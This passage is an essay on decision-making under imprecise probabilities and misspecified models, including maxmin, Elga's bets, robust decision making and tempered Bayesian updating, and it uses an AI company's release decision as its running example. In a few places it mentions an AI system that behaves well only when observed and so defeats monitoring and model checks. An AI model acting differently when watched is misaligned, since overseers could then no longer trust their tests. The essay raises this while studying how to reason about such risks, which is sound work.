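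Smets's version of the theory allows mass on the empty set, which contains none of the listed outcomes, and puts the mass produced by conflicting evidence there instead of discarding it. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, uses this mass to represent the fear that something unimagined may happen, and keeps it separate from suspended judgement about the listed possibilities. The idea works well for Zadeh's doctors, because a mass of 0.9999 on the empty set is a good reason to wonder whether the patient has some other illness. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) interprets such mass more narrowly, as a sign that the experts are inconsistent.

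Only the narrower interpretation fits Lohn's two outcomes, because there is no third outcome for his experts to have missed when they conflict by 0.29. Even with a longer list of outcomes, conflict would reveal an omission only if the omission made the experts disagree. If two experts both overlooked the drifting copies and were therefore certain of safety, they would not conflict, and the mass on the empty set would be zero.

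## Choosing when the probabilities are ambiguous

A company eventually has to release its AI system or withhold it, even if its auditors cannot agree on a probability. Suppose that after every test they can afford, the auditors will say only that the chance of a hidden fault, p, is between 1% and 20%. As before, releasing a sound system is worth 10, releasing a faulty one is worth −100, and withholding the system is worth 0, so

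expected utility of release = 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is 8.9 if p is 1% and −12 if p is 20%. The auditors' range includes values above and below the 9.1% threshold at which a precise Bayesian would change her decision, so the company needs another rule.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. As Formenti explains, a person who follows it values each option at its lowest expected utility across the probability functions in her credal set, then picks the option with the highest value. Releasing the system has a value of −12 and withholding it has a value of 0, so the company withholds it.

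The axioms behind maxmin weaken Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets maxmin reproduce Ellsberg's choices. In the three-colour urn, maxmin ranks red above blue because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for blue. It also ranks "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow", since their lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

The choice depends heavily on which functions are in the set. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that a person first discard the functions she considers too unreliable and then apply maxmin to the rest. If the company considered all estimates above 8% too unreliable, the lowest expected utility of release would be 1.2, and the company would release the system.

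Maxmax is the optimistic counterpart of maxmin. It uses the highest expected utility, which is 8.9 for release. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in which a person gives the worst case a weight w and the best case the remaining 1 − w. Release is then worth

−12w + 8.9(1 − w) = 8.9 − 20.9w

which is positive if w is below about 0.43. The weight measures pessimism, and no evidence about the system bears on it. Two companies with identical test results and weights of 0.40 and 0.45 would make opposite decisions.

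Other rules exclude some options without necessarily choosing between those that remain. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines three of them:

- E-admissibility: an option is permissible if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility of all the options, or ties it for highest.
- Maximality: an option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every function in the set.
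- Interval dominance: an option is permissible if its highest expected utility is at least as high as the lowest expected utility of each alternative.

| Rule | Value of release (withholding is worth 0) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability at the midpoint, 10.5% | −1.55 | Withhold |
| Maxmin | −12 | Withhold |
| Maxmax | 8.9 | Release |
| Hurwicz | 8.9 − 20.9w | Release if w is below 0.43 |
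| E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance | −12 to 8.9 | Either |

E-admissibility and maximality differ only when there are at least three options. Suppose the company could also run a pilot with a few customers, worth 4 if the system is sound and −44 if it is faulty, so its expected utility is 4 − 48p. The pilot beats withholding if p is 1% and beats full release if p is 20%, so maximality permits it. But whatever p is, either full release or withholding is better than the pilot, so E-admissibility excludes it. Interval dominance is the most lenient of the three rules. Chandler shows that it can even permit an option worth 1 in one state and 3 in another when an alternative is worth 2 and 4 in the same states.

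Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options leave a person unable to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing such incomparability was one of the reasons for adopting credal sets. That is a fair defense of credal sets as a way to record incomparability, but the company still has to decide what to do. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, lets a person's values narrow the choice further. For instance, she might choose the E-admissible option with the best worst case, which here is to withhold the system.

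### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a different approach in 2005. Their smooth ambiguity model keeps the Bayesian's probabilities of probabilities, but does not average them before choosing. If μ(P) is the probability that P is the right function,

value of an option = sum of μ(P) × φ(expected utility under P)

The curve φ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If it is a straight line, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If it bends downwards, like a risk-averse person's utility curve for money, a drop in expected utility under one probability function counts for more than an equal gain under another.

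Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the right figure is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 20%. A Bayesian averages these to 6.7% and releases the system, because release has an expected utility of 2.63. Now let φ(x) = −e^(−x/10). Release is worth 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × (−3.32) = −1.28, while withholding is worth φ(0) = −1. The company therefore withholds the system, although it has the same beliefs as the Bayesian.

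Formenti compares attitudes to uncertainty using a definition from Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci. Person A is more averse to uncertainty than person B if B would accept an uncertain option in place of a sure amount whenever A would. In the example, release is as good as a sure 2.63 for the Bayesian, a sure −2.5 for the company with this φ, and a sure −12 for a company that follows maxmin.

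The smooth model separates what a person believes from how cautious she is, and she can update μ by conditionalizing on new evidence. But it still needs second-level weights like the 70% and 30%, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

### When delay is ambiguous too

Maxmin has looked cautious so far because withholding the system was worth exactly 0. Now suppose customers may turn to a rival's less-tested system if the company withholds its own. Nobody knows how likely this is or how much harm it would do, so the company can say only that the expected utility of withholding is between −15 and 0.

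Although the company has learned nothing new about its own system, the lowest value of withholding is now −15, compared with −12 for release, so a company that follows maxmin releases the system. Under Hurwicz's rule, release is now better for every value of w. If another employee points out that release could provoke lawsuits with an expected cost of up to 5, the lowest value of release falls to −17, and a company that follows maxmin withholds it.

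A Bayesian may also change her mind when someone mentions a new cost, but the effect depends on how probable she thinks the cost is. If her p is 10.5% and she puts the expected cost of delay at 0.3, she still withholds the system. Maxmin uses the full −15 as long as one function in the set supports it, however far-fetched that function seems. Maxmin therefore favours whichever side has listed fewer ambiguous dangers for its own proposal, which may not be the side urging caution about AI. Someone who opposes a pause in AI development can apply it to the worst consequences of pausing.

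Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected maxmin in a series of essays in 2014. He argued that whatever a person calls her uncertainty, she has to turn all of it into odds before she can act, and that maxmin does this as though the open questions will turn out badly for her. The example with delay partly supports him. The company judges release as though p were 20% and withholding as though the loss from delay were 15, using the worse assumption for each option. A defender can answer that the company does not believe these assumptions and uses them only to guarantee a minimum. That guarantee is valuable if the set contains the right function and the company cares more about the minimum than about what it gives up to get it. It could give up as much as 8.9 by withholding a system that has only a 1% chance of a fault.

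### Dutch books

A precise Bayesian avoids these difficulties because she always has one number to act on. Several arguments conclude that only such a person can be fully rational. The oldest uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person considers acceptable one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. It goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti:

1. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.
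2. If her prices break the laws of probability, someone can offer her a Dutch book.
3. A rational person's prices do not expose her to a guaranteed loss.
4. So a rational person has a single probability for each event, and these probabilities obey the laws of probability.

A person with a credal set can reject the first premise. If her probabilities for a fault range from 1% to 20%, she might pay up to €1 for a ticket that pays €100 if the system is faulty, but sell one only for €20 or more. At any price in between, she would do neither. She would pay up to €80 for a ticket that pays €100 if the system is sound, and sell one for €99 or more. Nobody can exploit these prices, because buying both tickets costs her at most €81 for a certain €100, and selling both brings in at least €119.

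Williamson prefers the single price because a person's buying and selling limits may be a poor guide to her beliefs. Someone might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds simply because she dislikes betting. Kaplan replies that a number someone names under pressure may be arbitrary. The Dutch book argument therefore shows only that if a person has exact prices at which she would either buy or sell bets, those prices should obey the laws of probability, not that she should have such prices.

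### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a guaranteed gain instead of a guaranteed loss. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. You are about to receive two offers, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Accepting both bets earns you $5 whatever the weather. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion about H will not change in between. The argument then has four steps:

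1. A perfectly rational person in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
2. If a perfectly rational person can have imprecise probabilities, there is an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
3. No acceptable rule ensures that she accepts at least one of the bets.
4. So a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities.

Precise Bayesians satisfy the first premise automatically. They accept bet A if their probability for H is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. At 80%, bet A has an expected value of −$5, and at 10%, bet B has an expected value of −$7.50. E-admissibility therefore seems to let you reject each bet, and so reject both.

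Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. You could act on the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and it is unclear why evidence too vague to determine a probability should justify such an exact price. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after rejecting bet A, which would make you accept bet B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident of rain, even though your choice of coat is not evidence about the weather.

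You could also plan to accept bet B if you reject bet A. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting bet B would have the same consequences for her whether she had just rejected bet A or had never been offered it, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept bet B in one case and leave it optional in the other.

Elga's conclusion allows people with the same evidence to assign different probabilities, as long as each person's probability is a precise number. It would permit one auditor to say 2% and another 20%, but neither could rationally say "between 2% and 20%".

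### Replies to Elga

Chandler replies that a person who knows both offers are coming should take the second into account when she considers the first. The table shows the lowest expected values that Mahtani (2016) calculates in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* for someone with a probability range of 10% to 80%.

| Bet A | If she then accepts bet B | If she then rejects bet B |
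|---|---|---|
| Accepted | $5 | −$5 |
| Rejected | −$7.50 | $0 |

If she follows maxmin, she will accept bet B after accepting bet A and reject it after rejecting bet A. Accepting bet A therefore gives her a certain $5 and rejecting it a certain $0, so she accepts both bets. Chandler proves that under maxmin she accepts at least one bet whatever her range of probabilities, provided she is sure that she will remain rational, keep the same opinion about H, and remember her first choice. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still allow her to reject both.

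In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted this point about maxmin. So the third premise is false unless there is some other reason to reject maxmin, and he suggests one that concerns free information.

Mahtani argues that the reply works only if a person can predict her own behaviour. In Mahtani's view, someone with imprecise probabilities has unstable betting behaviour, so she cannot assume that she will accept bet B after accepting bet A. If she thinks there is only a 40% chance that she will then accept B, the lowest expected value of accepting A is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −$1, so she may still reject both bets. Mahtani thinks a defender of imprecise probabilities may be able to answer even this version of the argument, but only by accepting some drawbacks.

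*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a similar instability in the data used to train AI systems. Developers commonly teach a language model what people want by making people choose the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the two may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a system that learns from her choices. In their model, a system always leaves decisions to a fully rational human, but leaves them to a less rational one only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that such systems should allow for incomplete preferences.

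Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele dispute the first premise instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a rule may reasonably permit a person to reject both bets, as long as it does not require it. They add that if Elga's argument worked, a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law can also make a series of defensible choices that leaves her worse off than another series would have.

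Elga admits that he has no further argument for the first premise and simply asks readers to picture someone turning down both bets. Chandler notes that the premise does not follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option certain to be worse than another, because the person never has a single choice between "both" and "neither". If she did, all the rules above would exclude "neither". The practical lesson for a company with imprecise probabilities is to review related decisions together whenever it can anticipate them.

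Sud (2014) looks for a new rule that meets all of Elga's demands, while Sarah Moss disputes one of them. Susanna Rinard also proposes an alternative decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley objects that all three proposals have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices, which were one of the main reasons for wanting imprecise probabilities.

### Paying to avoid a free test

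Elga's remaining objection to maxmin is that it can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information, as Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2004. Elga argues that a rational person never pays to avoid free information that could help her decide, so maxmin is not a rule for rational people.

Suppose the company's records show that exactly 8% of its systems have the hidden fault. Release is then worth 10 − 8.8 = 1.2, so the company plans to release the system. Before it does, someone offers a free run of the tool that finds a certain pattern in half of all systems. Nobody knows whether the fault makes the pattern more or less common, so under the same assumptions as before, the chance of a fault will range from 1.6% to 14.4% whether or not the tool finds the pattern.

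At 14.4%, release is worth −5.84. A company that follows maxmin therefore knows that it will withhold the system after either result and end up with 0 instead of 1.2. It should refuse the free test, and would give up as much as 1.2 to prevent it.

As with Ellsberg's urn, the company could accept the information and plan to ignore it, but maxmin requires it to abandon the plan once the result is in. Economists call this conflict dynamic inconsistency. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think a rational person should carry out such a plan because people who keep their plans do better overall. Elga's comparison involving Sally is meant to count against this view too, since the company would be acting on a plan that its own rule no longer supports.

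The permissive rules do better here. Under E-admissibility, the company may release or withhold the system after the test, so it has no compelling reason to refuse the test. Bradley and Steele prove that such rules always permit accepting free information, though they may also permit refusing it. They think nobody with imprecise probabilities can do better, so they weaken the first premise to require that a rule never make refusing free information the only permissible choice.

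Maxmin handles Elga's bets but can forbid a free test, while E-admissibility allows the test but also lets a person turn down a guaranteed $5. For a company that develops AI, forbidding the test seems worse, because the company's safety depends on people continuing to look for problems. A precise Bayesian has neither fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that credal sets could still be the right way to represent a person's beliefs even if there were no good rule for choosing with them. The company can report a range of 1% to 20% and still use a single number to make the decision, as long as it doesn't present that number as the auditors' finding.

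### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, in which analysts focus less on choosing a decision rule and more on improving the options. They begin with the strategies under discussion instead of a forecast. They simulate each strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions to look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the strategies to deal with those conditions and repeat the process. Water agencies have used the method to plan for a changing climate.

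Analysts often measure performance by regret, the difference between what a strategy achieves and what the best available strategy would have achieved under the same assumptions. In the release example with no penalty for delay, the maximum regret is 8.9 for withholding the system, 12 for full release and 5.6 for the pilot. E-admissibility excludes the pilot because it is never the best option, but an analyst who wants a strategy that does tolerably well across the whole range has a reason to keep it.

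The pilot does badly because of the loss of 44 if the system is faulty. Suppose the engineers add monitoring that stops the pilot at the first sign of trouble and reduces the loss to 14. The pilot's expected utility becomes 4 − 18p, which is 3.8 if p is 1% and 0.4 if p is 20%. It now beats withholding the system under every function in the set, so all the rules for ranges exclude withholding. The company must still choose between the pilot and full release, and full release is better if p is below about 6.5%. But people who disagree about p can at least agree not to withhold the system.

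This is the method's main advantage over the rules, which take the options as given. The method still depends on which assumptions the analysts choose to vary. The improved pilot's worst-case value is 0.4 only if the monitoring works, and a system that behaves well only when observed would defeat it. The loss would then be 44 again, and the pilot would be worth −5.6 if p is 20%. The analysts would find this weakness in the computer runs if they had varied how well the monitoring works, but not if they had treated it as fixed.

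## Bayesian learning when every model is wrong

The decision rules for a range of probabilities assume that the right probability lies somewhere in the range. A Bayesian can hope to find that probability by collecting more data if the assumption holds. Otherwise, she will usually still become more confident as the data come in, but in a false conclusion.

### The closest wrong model

Suppose the company's engineers disagree about how often an AI system fails at a routine job. The failure rate is 1% in one model and 10% in the other, and the company considers the two models equally likely. The true rate is 3%, so both are wrong. Failures are independent across jobs, and a typical run of 1,000 jobs has 30 failures.

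A clean job has a probability of 99% under one model and 90% under the other, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% model by 1.1. A failure divides those odds by 10. After 970 clean jobs and 30 failures, the odds are

1.1⁹⁷⁰ / 10³⁰ ≈ 14 billion to one in favour of 1%

The prior hardly matters, since even someone who began with odds of a million to one in favour of 10% would end up with odds of about 14,000 to one in favour of 1%.

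Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior still ends up confined to a particular set of models. In standard cases these are the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q, it is

R(p‖q) = sum over outcomes s of p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s))

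Relative entropy is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the true rate is 3%, it is 0.0132 for the 1% model and 0.0365 for the 10% model. The logarithm of the odds in favor of the 1% model grows by the difference, 0.0234, per job on average, which gives the factor of 14 billion over 1,000 jobs.

The model closest in relative entropy need not be the one whose failure rate is numerically closest to the true rate. If the true rate were 5%, the 1% model would be off by four percentage points and the 10% model by five. But 50 failures in 1,000 jobs would put the odds at about 48 billion to one in favour of the 10% model, because relative entropy heavily penalises a model that treats a fairly common event as rare. The 10% model is closer in relative entropy whenever the true rate is above about 3.97%.

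At exactly that rate, the two models are equally close and the odds never settle. After 10,000 jobs, the odds have roughly a two-in-three chance of exceeding a billion to one in favor of one model or the other, and with enough further data they will reverse. Berk's paper includes an example of this failure to converge. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), he gave conditions under which the posterior converges on a single point even though the model is wrong.

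Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. They required that the prior put enough probability near the closest model and that the collection of models not be too complex. In one of their examples, a Bayesian who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed can still learn the right curve, so a wrong model may be good enough for some purposes.

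When someone believes all their models are false, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest interpreting each model's probability as the probability that it is the best available approximation to the truth. On that interpretation, the odds of 14 billion to one are justified, because the 1% model is the closer of the two to the truth. The company makes a mistake only if it treats that model as true and expects 100 failures in the next 10,000 jobs instead of 300.

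The losses from this mistake can continue indefinitely. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which a person can repeatedly bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. She thinks the coin lands heads either 90% or 40% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time. The 40% model is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so she ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. She never concludes that she should stop, even though she sees the coin land heads more often than tails.

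### Checking a model against its predictions

The company gets no warning from the posterior. If the true rate had been 1%, a typical run would have put the odds for the 1% model at about 10³¹ to one. With either that result or the actual one, the probability of the 1% model is practically 100%.

The calculation does contain evidence that something is wrong. The probability of exactly 30 failures in 1,000 jobs is about one in seven million under the 1% model, and far lower under the 10% model. Under a 3% rate, which is not on the list, it is about 7%. But Bayes' theorem divides by the overall probability of the evidence, so the probabilities of the listed models sum to 1 again however badly they all predicted the data.

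A predictive check uses the information that this division removes. The company can simulate many runs of 1,000 jobs from its fitted model and compare them with the real run. Under the 1% model, only about one run in five million would have 30 or more failures, so the company should stop trusting the model.

Whether a check finds a problem with the models depends on what it compares. Before the trials, the company's two models together predicted either about 10 failures or about 100, with equal probability. If the company had checked only whether 30 was unusually high or low under that forecast, it would have noticed nothing, because half of the probability was on each side of 30. To notice the problem, it would have had to check how probable a result near 30 was.

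Applied Bayesians have long checked their models. The statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong, advised scientists to look for errors that matter and not worry about unimportant ones. If the true failure rate were 1.1%, a million jobs would be enough data to reject the 1% model decisively, but the company could keep using it for most purposes.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe checks that changed their conclusions about American voters. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted its predictions against survey data, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in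 rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the new model also failed, especially once they wanted estimates for different ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

A check can only reveal errors that affect the collected data, so the faulty system in the earlier example, which behaves well under observation, would pass this check too.

### Whether checking is Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi think a common view of Bayesian inference is wrong and has discouraged good practice. On this view, the posterior contains everything a person should conclude from the data, so there is nothing left to check. They report meeting Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in whether their models fitted, because they considered a Bayesian model subjective by definition.

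Gelman and Shalizi compare the scientist to a principal who relies on an agent. The agent is an idealised Bayesian, often approximated by software, who is certain that one of the hypotheses on a fixed list is exactly true and learns only by conditionalization. The scientist does not believe that any of them is exactly true. She uses the agent to work out what her assumptions imply, then tests those implications and changes the assumptions if the implications fail. Gelman and Shalizi consider this closer to Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists try to refute their theories, than to the gradual accumulation of support for one theory over another.

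A more traditional Bayesian can answer that the company's real mistake was its prior, and that a better one would have made a separate check unnecessary. If the company had given a rate of 3% a prior probability of one in a thousand, the 1,000 jobs would have put the odds at about 1,000 to one in favour of 3% over 1%. A prior spread evenly over all possible rates would have led to an estimate of 3.1%.

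That answer works here because every possible failure rate is easy to list. But the longer list still assumes that the jobs are independent, and failures might come in clusters. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a social science model that came close to including every systematic influence. Conditionalization also doesn't tell a person what probability to give a model she adds after a failed check. If she adds a 3% failure rate because she has just seen 30 failures in 1,000 jobs, she needs new data to test it fairly.

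Gelman's position belongs fully to neither side of the old dispute between Bayesians and their critics. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of comments on a book by a philosopher critical of Bayesianism, notes that Gelman considers his approach essentially the same in spirit as Mayo's. Mayo holds that evidence supports a claim only if it comes from a test that would probably have exposed the claim's errors. A person can fit a model with Bayes' theorem and use Mayo's standard to decide whether to keep it, but this violates Precise Bayesianism's requirement that she learn by conditionalization alone.

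### Tempered updating

Another remedy is to learn more slowly. In tempered updating, a person raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before she multiplies it by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

If η is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization, and if η is 0, she ignores the data. With an η of 0.1, the company's 1,000 jobs would put the odds at about 10 to one in favour of the 1% model instead of 14 billion to one. But this only delays such extreme odds, because 10,000 jobs would bring them back to about 14 billion to one.

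Tempering is more useful when the posterior fails to settle on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced such a failure with simulated data. About half of their points lay exactly at zero, and the other half were scattered around a flat line. The models ranged from that flat line to complicated curves, and all of them wrongly assumed that the scatter was the same everywhere. The flat line was the closest model in relative entropy and had substantial prior probability. But as the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly.

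This happens because a Bayesian predicts with an average of her models, and an average of many bad curves can be unlike any one of them. Here, the average gave the observed data a higher probability than the flat line did, but it was worse at predicting where the next point would be. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence need much stronger conditions when the model is wrong.

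Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate η by how well it would have predicted later data from earlier data. In one example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not slow the learning enough. They acknowledge that it is unclear how often such failures occur with real data.

SafeBayes selects an η far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the company's case, the posterior concentrates very quickly on the 1% model, so the method would probably give no warning.

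### A penalty for departing from the models

Checks and tempering change how a person learns, but she may have to act before she finds a better model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a decision rule for someone who takes her models seriously but suspects they are all wrong.

They call the models she can defend on the basis of theory or evidence structured models. All other probability distributions are unstructured. She doesn't believe in any of these, but uses them to see how badly an option could turn out if her structured models were somewhat wrong. In the most convenient version of the rule,

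value of an option = minimum over all p of [expected utility under p + λ × R(p‖q)]

where q is the structured model closest to p. One can imagine an adversary who picks the distribution p that makes the option look worst, but must pay a price for moving away from the structured models. The price per unit of relative entropy is λ, so a low λ represents a strong fear of misspecification. With only one structured model, the rule reduces to the multiplier preferences that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into economics in 2001.

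Nobody has to search through all the possible distributions, because the minimum has a simple formula. For one structured model q and utilities u, it is

value = −λ × ln(sum over states s of q(s) × e^(−u(s)/λ))

If a project has a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a utility of −100, and otherwise a utility of 0, its value is −λ × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e^(100/λ)).

| λ | Adversary's probability of catastrophe | Expected utility at that probability | Penalty added back | Value |
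|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 6.9% | −6.9 | 3.8 | −3.1 |
| 20 | 60% | −60.0 | 41.9 | −18.1 |
| 10 | 99.6% | −99.6 | 45.6 | −54.0 |

The company would accept a guaranteed cost of 5 to prevent the catastrophe if λ were 10 or 20, but not if λ were 50. The decision changes at a λ of about 36.

With more than one structured model, the rule uses whichever gives the lowest value. If the company adds a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the value is −2 with an infinite λ and about −6 with a λ of 50. An infinite λ makes the rule identical to maxmin expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe maxmin as neutral towards misspecification. Maxmin is cautious about which model in the set is right, but it assumes that one of them is.

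They also give a less pessimistic version, in which the decision maker has a prior over the structured models. She calculates a penalised value for each model and combines these values using her prior. This lets her worry a lot that her models are wrong without worrying much about which is best.

### What could fix λ

Under the rule's axioms, someone with a lower λ is more averse to misspecification, but the axioms don't determine λ's value. This is a serious gap, because the same 1% risk in the table can be worth −3 or −54 depending on λ.

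The size of λ is also hard to judge by intuition, because λ is measured in units of utility. A λ of 50 looks mild when the catastrophe is a loss of 100. When the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, but the project's value with a λ of 50 is about −770. Someone who chose λ with ordinary business losses in mind, and then applied the rule to human extinction, would act almost as though extinction were certain.

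The results also depend on the form of the penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss an alternative to relative entropy called the Gini criterion, which is the expected utility minus the variance of the utilities divided by 2λ. Its penalty is nearly equal to the relative entropy penalty for small departures from a model but very different for large ones. With a λ of 10, the project is worth −6 under the Gini criterion and −54 under relative entropy, and the adversary's probability of catastrophe is 10.9% instead of 99.6%.

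The company can judge a λ by whether the adversary's distribution is believable. Suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, and 20 years have passed without one. If the true chance were 6.9%, as with a λ of 50, the probability of 20 years without a catastrophe would still be 24%. If it were 60%, as with a λ of 20, the probability would be about one in 90 million. The record gives the company a reason to reject a λ of 20 as too pessimistic, but it doesn't clearly rule out 50.

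Lanzani's proposal makes the fear of misspecification depend on how well the models have explained past data. His person updates her probabilities for the models by Bayes' theorem, and separately adjusts λ using a measure of fit:

1/λ = ln(L* / L) / (c × t)

Here L is the probability that the best structured model gives to the data, L* is the highest probability that any distribution in a much broader class gives to them, t is the number of observations, and c is a positive constant. In the example with failure rates of 1% and 10%, a rate of 3% best fits 30 failures in 1,000 jobs. It makes the data about 520,000 times as probable as the 1% model does. Taking the logarithm of that ratio and then dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0132, so λ is about 76 × c, and it stays near that value however much data the company collects. If 3% had been on the list, this figure of 0.0132 would instead have fallen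 towards zero, and the company would eventually have behaved like an ordinary Bayesian.

This solves the problem of the losing bets on tails. The 40% model is 0.081 from the truth in relative entropy, and the person stops betting if λ is below about 2.5, which requires c below 0.2. She only needs to notice that her models keep predicting badly and become more cautious, even if she never discovers that the true figure is 60%.

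Lanzani shows that for many decision problems some value of c has two useful properties. In the long run, the person does almost as well as she could have guaranteed herself whatever happened, and if one of her models is nearly right, she does almost as well as if she had known the truth. If she consistently adjusts λ faster or more slowly than this formula does, she can lose one of these properties. If she is too lenient towards her models, she goes on acting as though the closest one were true, and if she is too demanding, she ends up preparing for the worst case.

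Even a decision-maker that adjusts its concern about misspecification to how well its models explain the data may never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well. It then worries less about misspecification and tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain the effects of that policy badly, so it returns to the conservative one.

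The proposal requires choosing c instead of λ, and no single c is certain to work for every problem. The proposal also depends on repeated outcomes. A company could measure how badly its models had predicted minor failures of AI systems and use that to set λ for a catastrophe. This would be better than choosing λ by intuition, but it assumes that the models are about as reliable for catastrophes as for minor failures, which the company cannot verify from minor failures alone.

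Adding models may also be a reason to change λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues observe in an earlier version of their paper that if λ stays the same, adding structured models can lower an option's value but not raise it. But someone who has added many models may reasonably be less afraid that all of them are wrong, and λ should then rise. As a result, a company that worked hard to think of more models could become less cautious overall.

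### Events that every model rules out

Suppose the project could also cause a second kind of catastrophe, with a utility of −1,000, to which every structured model gives a probability of zero. This adds zero multiplied by e^(1000/λ) to the sum in the formula. The value of the project with a λ of 20 is therefore still −18.1, and no λ above zero would make the second catastrophe affect the value.

This is because relative entropy becomes infinite when p gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. The adversary can raise a probability from 1% to 60% for a finite penalty, but the penalty for raising one from zero is infinite. With a λ of 20, the project's value would fall from −18 to about −724 if even one structured model gave the second catastrophe a probability of one in a million.

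This follows from one of the axioms, which requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two options if all the structured models imply that they are certain to have the same consequences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues adopt the axiom because it gives the structured models a special status, but it also means that she will not pay anything for protection against an event that is impossible under all her structured models. The worst case considered by Lanzani's most pessimistic learners also leaves out such events.

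Someone could drop the axiom and use a finite penalty. For example, the adversary might incur a penalty of 200 for each unit of probability moved to the second catastrophe. Moving all of it would then incur a penalty of 200 and reduce expected utility by 1,000, so the company would treat the catastrophe as certain and value the project at −800. If the penalty were 1,200 per unit instead, the adversary would not move any probability there, and the second catastrophe would again have no effect. The models can't be used to choose the penalty, because their only information about the event is that it will not happen.

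Even a finite penalty applies only to events in the state space. The company's models exclude the second catastrophe, but the company can still describe it and say how bad it would be. It can do neither for a failure mode outside the state space, such as the drifting copies. The rule can therefore protect the company if a catastrophe it estimated at 1% is really 5% likely, but not if the catastrophe is missing from the state space.

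## Hypothesis spaces meant to include every possibility

A Bayesian can reply that catastrophes are missing because the list of hypotheses is too short, and that the solution is a list that includes every possibility. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover every pattern a computer could produce. Nobody can use it directly, but some Bayesians regard it as the ideal that real reasoners should approximate. If they are right, unawareness is a limitation of people and their computers rather than of Bayesian updating itself.

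### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff induction treats everything a reasoner observes as a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next bit. The hypotheses are computer programs that print such strings. An n-bit program has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 20-bit program has about a billion times the weight of a 50-bit one. Each new bit eliminates the programs that printed something else, and the reasoner predicts the next bit using the weights of the programs that remain.

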